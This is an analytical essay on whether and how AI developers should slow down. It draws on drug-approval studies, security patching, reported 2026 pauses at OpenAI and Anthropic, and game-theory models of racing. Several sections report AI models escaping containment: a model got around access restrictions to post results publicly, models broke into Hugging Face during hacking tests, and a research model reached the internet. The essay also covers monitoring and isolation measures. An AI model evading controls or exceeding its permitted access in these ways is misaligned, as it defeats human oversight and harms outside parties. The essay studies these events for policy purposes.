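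Gans also assumes that learning is proportional to use. This is too pessimistic about common faults, which a small staged rollout can catch with little more exposure to harm than laboratory testing. If 1% adoption were certain to reveal the harm, the total payoff in the example would be about 0.53, compared with 0.34 from adopting everywhere, even if society could never withdraw that 1%.

But some harms don't appear in small trials. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly once everyone uses it. He also suggests that AI could make school assessment harder and discourage students, but over a longer period give them new ways to learn. A trial in one classroom would not show how universities and employers respond when every school uses the tool. This creates a dilemma for a cautious developer, because only a large trial would reveal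 such effects, and a large trial may be hard to reverse.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. His model adds another option, preparing for harm in advance. Better cybersecurity or more generous support for people who lose their jobs would reduce the damage from a mistaken release, so society would have less need to learn about the danger first, whether by waiting or by experimenting.

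### Speed and safety in drug approval

Neither model has helped much in measuring the trade-off, because nobody has long-run data on AI releases. Drug regulation has several decades of such data. In 1992, the US Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for quicker decisions. The FDA then had to decide on most standard drugs within 12 months (later 10) and on priority drugs, those that are most medically important, within six. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

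In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it was later withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. At first they reported such problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

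The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrections that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings, and said the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few missing warnings could noticeably change the comparison.

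Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the work on 337 drugs. They first showed that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. Priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and approvals became rare again after the deadline. There was no such rush before 1992. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

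Carpenter and colleagues also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same point in their review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. They were checking whether the FDA approves clearly good drugs early and leaves until last the doubtful ones, which would have caused trouble even without a deadline. They suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when staff should be settling the warnings on the label and planning how to manage known risks.

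Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, who was an FDA economist, dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and accounting for more such factors, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Because so few drugs were withdrawn, reasonable choices about the data can lead to different answers.

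Later evidence gives some support to both sides. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers 222 treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Treatments approved near the review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. But those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, the opposite of what we would expect if short reviews were themselves dangerous. Rushing to meet a deadline may add more risk than a short review does, although here too the safest treatments may have been the easiest for the FDA to approve.

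Even if hurried drug approvals did cause harm, patients may still have been better off overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the harm was about 56,000 years lost. They got this figure by assuming that the faster reviews were to blame for every drug submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and that none of those drugs had helped anyone.

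The bound is less extreme than it sounds, because it relied on voluntary reports to the FDA from doctors, companies and patients. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, those reports included only 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues (2005) used a Californian health plan's records instead and estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, at least 38,000 people died. At about 16 years of life lost per death, that is more than 600,000 years from one drug, twice the highest estimate of the years saved by faster review.

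This shows how much an average can depend on one rare mistake with a widely used product. It does not show that faster review did more harm than good. An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might also have approved Vioxx. Counting only the harms people report makes a mistake like Vioxx look small, and AI developers who rely on complaints have the same problem.

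Drug companies must also test their products on patients under supervision before the FDA reviews them, and AI developers have no equivalent obligation in most places. The deadline studies are therefore most relevant to the last weeks before a launch. A company that announces a release date in advance may recreate the FDA's rush, with staff deciding on safeguards and warnings when it is hardest to ask for more time. It could avoid this without lengthening the process by setting the date only after the safety work is finished.

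### Security repairs

An ordinary fault does harm at a fairly steady rate until somebody repairs it, but a security flaw becomes more dangerous to users who wait once developers publish a repair. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what the repair changed, and work out how to attack everyone who has not installed it. A slow rollout can therefore put the last users at greater risk than they faced before the repair came out.

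Installing a repair immediately has its own risk, as the hurried updates of November 2026 may have shown. Suppose a company expects a successful attack to cost $10 million. A new repair has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million outage, so the expected cost of installing it untested is $20,000. Each day of testing would halve the remaining chance of an outage.

If there is a 2% chance of an attack each day, waiting a day costs $200,000 on average and saves $10,000, so the company should install the repair at once. If the chance is only 0.01% a day, waiting costs $1,000 a day. The first day of testing is then worthwhile, and so are the next three, which save $5,000, $2,500 and $1,250. The fifth would save only $625, less than it costs. The first day breaks even when the daily chance of attack is 0.1%.

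Models that help attackers find and exploit flaws quickly make it more dangerous for defenders to wait while they test repairs, but models can also shorten that wait by helping with the tests. As long as attackers don't get the same tools at the same time, delaying better tools for defenders therefore leaves systems vulnerable for longer, whereas delaying a better chatbot for the public does not.

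The calculation also treats each company separately, but a supplier's mistake can stop millions of machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did. A supplier should therefore usually be more cautious than any one customer. It may have only hours to release a repair, but even a staged rollout that takes less than a day can catch a repair that stops machines from starting. Customers can sometimes gain time by turning off the vulnerable feature until they have tested the repair.

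AI developers also make security repairs to their own safeguards. When someone finds a jailbreak that extracts dangerous help, the developer of a hosted model can quickly add a classifier that blocks it. A hasty classifier will probably refuse some harmless requests, but acting quickly is usually right because that mistake is much easier to undo than the harm the classifier prevents. The developer can relax the classifier a week later, but cannot take back instructions for an attack that someone has already copied.

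### What would developers do with more time?

Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei raises this objection to the first prominent calls for a pause, which came in 2023. He writes that a pause "made little sense" then because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

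He thinks the current models are different because they can deceive and cheat, and sometimes do, which gives researchers real examples to work on. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it learning how to make models reliably do what their developers intend. He also wants the time for public debate about how to use the technology.

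Amodei applies similar reasoning to laws. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. It now wants outside testing of the most powerful models to be mandatory, and the government to have the power to block their release.

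The contrast with 2023 is probably overstated. Anthropic's own researchers published a study of sycophancy in AI assistants in October 2023, so the problem was already visible in the weaker models of that time. OpenAI's release process still had no test for it a year and a half later, when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. More time in 2023 might have helped developers act on what researchers already knew, even if it would have taught them little about swarms of AI agents.

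Amodei's argument is still plausible for the dangers that worry him most. Researchers could hardly have studied how hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack before such agents existed. But "an extra year or two" is his judgement, which no experiment supports. A developer could make the claim easier to check by stating what work it would do in the extra time and what results it would need before continuing.

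Grace lists objections to slowing AI that she has heard from others. One is that safety research done long before dangerous AI exists may be of little use, so developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they safely can and stop there. Amodei's position is similar, and both have the weakness that developers may not recognise when to stop. Another objection is that slowing down is futile because it only postpones a disaster by a few years. Grace thinks people are too quick to treat a limited delay as worthless. A few years would matter a great deal to those living through them, and might be long enough to find a solution.

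The most serious objection to a pause is that progress could catch up afterwards. Suppose AI capabilities rise by 10 points a year on some scale and become dangerous at 30 points, three years from now. Developers stop training new models for a year, but chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas. When training resumes, capabilities might rise by 20 points a year until they reach the level they would have reached without the pause. That would happen at the end of the second year, and the models would still become dangerous at the end of the third.

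In that case, the pause does not delay the danger. Researchers get a year to study today's models, but only one year instead of two to study those between 0 and 20 points. The public also has to adapt to two years of change in one. If the danger starts at 15 points instead, it arrives after 21 months rather than 18, so a year's pause delays it by three months.

The catch-up might well be smaller than this. Researchers get some of their ideas from training new models, which they could not do during the pause. Amodei believes that AI's growing ability to help build its successors is the main reason progress has accelerated since the summer of 2026. If he is right, the pause would also deprive researchers of better AI assistants that would have sped up their work.

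Pacing avoids the sudden jump if the limit stays in place. At 5 points a year, the models in the example would take six years to become dangerous instead of three, and researchers would have twice as long with the models at each level. But if developers dropped the limit after a year, much of that extra time could be lost, as it could after a pause. Developers would also need to prevent accumulated chips and unpublished methods from producing the same burst of progress later.

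## How much can one developer achieve by slowing down alone?

A developer that thinks waiting is worthwhile can slow down without anyone else's agreement. It can hold back a release, stop a training run, or keep a new model away from its own researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down on their own in some of these ways.

### Holding back a release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay served much less purpose, because in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own re-creation of the full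 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair as many flaws as they could before attackers had similar tools.

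The head start lasted months at most. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public nine weeks later, though with safeguards against misuse. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. A model meets that definition if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The two companies used different tests, but a rival probably had comparable abilities by August at the latest. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* had predicted in April that such abilities would not stay with a few American companies for long.

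A few months can still help if defenders use them. But Microsoft, one of the original partners, was still addressing more than 1,200 flaws in November alone. Although stronger models had probably found some of these since April, the head start was too short for defenders to finish the work.

### Models the public never sees

A company can still use a model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the partners received it. If a model helps researchers build its successor, a restricted release may not slow development at all.

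Internal use can also affect outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

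OpenAI paused staff access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also added monitoring of whole sessions, because a series of steps can lead to a bad result even when each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

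This was a staged rollout inside one company, and at a modest cost it caught behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

### When the testing does the damage

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the limits of delaying a release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of those abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

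The model was unreleased and still in internal testing, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes, so postponing its launch by a year would not have prevented the attack. Longer testing might even have made an attack more likely, because every hacking test with reduced safeguards is another chance for the model to escape. Better isolation could have prevented the attack. OpenAI could also have prevented it by not building or testing such a capable model until the isolation was ready, but that would have meant slowing development itself.

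Anthropic had similar failures. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes the company's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test because an outside partner had set up the isolation wrongly. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. At about 1 in 47,000 runs, such failures are rare, but a company that tests on this scale can expect to see some.

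### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

After the break-in, OpenAI began to restrict its development as well as its releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its first pause, and the company announced a second in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then presented several voluntary steps by Anthropic as a demonstration of the laws he wants. Two of these steps directly limit development.

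| Announced | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment before the largest run |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training and evaluation of the latest models, and their use with tools | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |
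| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of the next model, from November until at least January | Access to existing models | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones, for 14 days | Other uses of the new model | The end of the 14 days |

The break-in and the discovery that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to the August pause. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. Many of Astra's training and evaluation runs had still not resumed on 18 August.

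OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure for the delays, but said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This extra computing power will still be needed after the pause ends. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alarm should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

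Customers would hardly have noticed OpenAI's pause in training. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. A pause in training mostly delays later models, and a company can still release the ones it has nearly finished.

The second pause came on a Friday, hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing cases from the summer when its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, connects the two. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and reached the internet.

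According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more alignment work, so it lost the computing time used for that run and the time spent waiting. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared.

The second escape shows that the August pause had not made the training environment secure, though it had probably helped. At the time of the July break-in, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools, and OpenAI considered the September escape less serious. Although the alarm came quickly, TechSpot reports that a kill switch failed.

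OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company then built an offline training environment and set its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found some, including new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI set out these stronger defences as part of resuming frontier training. Two weeks in August had not been enough to find all these weaknesses, and OpenAI probably could not have known that without looking for them.

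### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, which a thief could copy and run without Anthropic's safeguards. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to other projects, including alignment, which addresses the usual objection that nobody will use the time a pause provides.

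Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Delaying it by six weeks may delay the finished model by about as long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead, and if it were one month ahead, it would fall behind.

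A reader of that post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2 and might have planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. In that case, it gave up little. Another reader replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. The staff transfers would be an odd choice if the delay were only for show, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up without knowing the original schedule.

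The 14-day wait addresses a different problem, recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. When Anthropic finishes a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait two weeks before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on such self-improvement.

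At first the wait would delay research only slightly, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their research 30% faster. In 14 days without it, they miss 4.2 days' worth of work at the old speed. Making that up takes about 3 days with the new model, so the wait delays the next model by about 3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 7 days.

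A 14-day wait delays progress more as models contribute more to research. If a model could design its successor in a week and the previous model helped little, the wait would lengthen the cycle from one week to three. The wait therefore has the strongest effect in the situation Amodei fears most, though it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days proposed for a legal version.

A 14-day wait may also reveal faults that Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview was too short to catch, because staff can use the new model for other tasks in the meantime and watch what it does. They would learn less if they left it idle, or if its worst behaviour appeared only in the kind of research they were not yet using it for.

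### When company rules require a pause

A company can also commit itself in advance to slowing down. Several large AI developers have published safety frameworks saying what they will do if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

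In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so this rule required it to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had reached that level. Because it had defined the dangerous ability in advance, its staff did not first have to agree on what would count as a reason to slow down.

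But the rule apparently would not have stopped the July break-in, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had rated its previous models High for hacking, not Critical. The company now says it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is rewriting the framework because models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The rewrite could close the gap, or it could loosen the rules just as they begin to constrain the company.

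Most of these frameworks leave too much to companies' discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. For serious steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

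The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. They also predate the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's actions in August went further than a reader of such documents might have predicted. Still, a company that hasn't made firm commitments can become either more or less cautious, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

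They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that Anthropic is two months ahead and can no longer show that its model is safe. Under the revised policy, which the post quotes, the company must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or until it has used up its lead.

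Tying the pause to its lead makes Anthropic's promise easier to keep, because the company never has to fall behind. But it also makes the length of the pause depend on the competition rather than the size of the danger. If researchers need six months to repair a serious fault and Anthropic is two months ahead, the pause covers a third of the time they need. Anthropic can also only estimate its lead, because its rivals have unreleased models too.

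The post suggests that even a two-month pause would put Anthropic under enormous pressure. In its scenario, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value every day and probably tries the cheapest repairs first. That figure is invented, but a real pause would also bring pressure, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Outside penalties are small by comparison. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are also harder to prove when the wording is vague.

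### Is it worth slowing down alone?

The most certain benefit is fewer faults at the company that slows down. OpenAI's pauses led to better isolation and much wider monitoring, and the company probably would not have made those changes as quickly while training at full speed. But one company's improvement reduces only its own share of the danger. If five developers each cause two serious incidents a year and one of them halves its number, the total falls from ten to nine.

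The benefit is larger if that company has the most capable models, because those models can do the most damage. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a leader that holds back may also slow the companies that learn from it, at least a little, for as long as it remains the leader.

One company's example can also change what others do. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says recruitment makes it work. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He also reports that a White House accord has recommended steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Other companies can copy a practice like that without losing much time. A six-week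 delay is harder to copy, and its effect on recruitment is less certain, since some researchers want to work wherever the strongest models are.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, according to Lotz. If customers move to a less careful rival, some of the safety gain is lost. The slower company may also lose influence over laws and industry standards, though publicly giving something up could make its advice more credible.

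Amodei argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives a numerical example of this reasoning. A company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it quickly builds the most powerful AI itself, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake to the company, because it would lower the chance from 80% to 60%.

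The comparison assumes the company would otherwise finish first and its rivals ignore its decision. Suppose instead it has only an even chance of finishing first, so carrying on gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that if the company stopped and this persuaded the others to slow down, the chance would rise to 90%. Stopping would then be better if it had more than a one in three chance of persuading them. If the company were certain to finish first, stopping would need more than a two in three chance.

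The 80% and 60% are also a company's estimates of itself and its rivals, and its rivals may reverse them. Each could then decide to keep going because it believes it is the safer one, and at most one would be right. A delay of a few weeks is much easier to choose than a complete stop, since the company keeps most of its position and still gets time for repairs. One company acting alone can realistically make a short delay, but a fault that takes a year to understand needs a longer one than any of these companies has so far been willing to accept.

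## Why do competing developers find it hard to slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement is hard to reach.

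Axios reported that the employees who signed that summer's open letter on pacing AI also said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down by itself. When Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

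Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard explanation for why companies can't simply slow down even when they would all prefer to.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows what each gains, with A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
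| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed.

Promises don't solve this. If A believes B's promise to slow down, A still gains 2 by racing.

### How quickly must a developer notice cheating?

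Developers make this choice many times, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose both slow down until one races, and then both race in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

Slowing forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A cheater gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Slowing is at least as good when

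*3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)*

which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A developer that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one has no reason to cheat.

If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the cheater gets 5 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes *w*³ ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least about 0.79. At a weight of 0.7, slowing forever is worth 10, while cheating is worth 7.3 if noticed after one round and 12.1 if noticed after three.

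Restraint can therefore last only if developers can detect cheating soon enough. If each round is a month and the weight is 0.9, they must detect it within six months, because a developer that can cheat undetected for seven gains more than it would by holding back.

The weight a developer gives to future rounds depends on both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A company that expects to build a decisive system within the year has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards. If both developers know which round is the last, both will race in it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

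Quick detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to race in every round, neither gains by slowing down, however well each can monitor the other.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result when stopping is permanent and further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, although they may develop further than a monopolist would. If they find out too slowly, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

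Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, the firms race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, detecting somewhat faster whether a rival has stopped can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Even faster detection removes this problem.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people chose the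 unsafe option. But a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high in the round after an opponent chose it.

Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though the statistical support for that is weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and the players were not running companies. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

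### How much safety would a racing team give up?

The two-developer game allows only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, lets each team choose any level of precautions from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

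A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster.

The results also depend on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is 1, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is as large as the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

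| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger falls when there is less enmity between teams or when skill matters more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

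Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when all the teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, its precautions are 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how it compares with the others has less reason to cut its precautions that far.

This doesn't contradict the repeated game, where restraint depends on developers watching each other, because the two models involve different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but they choose only once, so they can't use that knowledge to reward or punish anyone. In the repeated game, developers learn whether a rival has kept to the agreement. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company was respecting a limit without revealing how good its models were.

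### What makes cooperation more likely?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the level of trust as a number. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's view, that its rival will cooperate by developing AI responsibly. Cooperating is then the better choice when

*p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*

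Here *a* is the payoff when both developers cooperate (3 in the game above), *b* when only the rival defects (0), *c* when only the developer defects (5), and *d* when both defect (1). The condition becomes 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which is never true, so a developer would not slow down in a single round even if it trusted its rival completely.

Suppose that regulation or angry customers reduced the payoff for racing against a slow rival from 5 to 2. A developer would then slow down if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

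Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates while its rival defects, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. The last four are changes to the payoffs. In the modified game, raising *a* to 4, raising *b* to 0.5, lowering *c* to 1 or lowering *d* to 0.5 would each cut the trust required from one half to one third.

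Some of these changes are easier to make than others. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. If rivals believe a promise like this, they have less to lose by being careful. Companies can also make *d* look worse to each other by sharing evidence of dangers that some of them had underestimated.

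Trust between companies tends to reinforce itself, and so does distrust. A company that sees its rival become more suspicious has reason to become more suspicious too. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest some forgiveness, so that one misunderstanding doesn't end cooperation. Threatening to race forever after a single breach is useful for calculation, but it would be a poor rule for companies that sometimes misread each other.

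Industries have policed themselves with mixed success. Observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, above a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the institute and can impose penalties.

Askell and colleagues analyze what they call pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. That advantage isn't certain, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. If those benefits are large enough, a developer loses little by slowing down.

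### When would firms pace themselves for profit?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. Safety work raises the level of capability that people can handle, at a fixed speed slower than full development. There is no danger while both firms stay below that level. Once either firm goes above it, both face a risk of disaster, which can grow with the distance above the level. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until one happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

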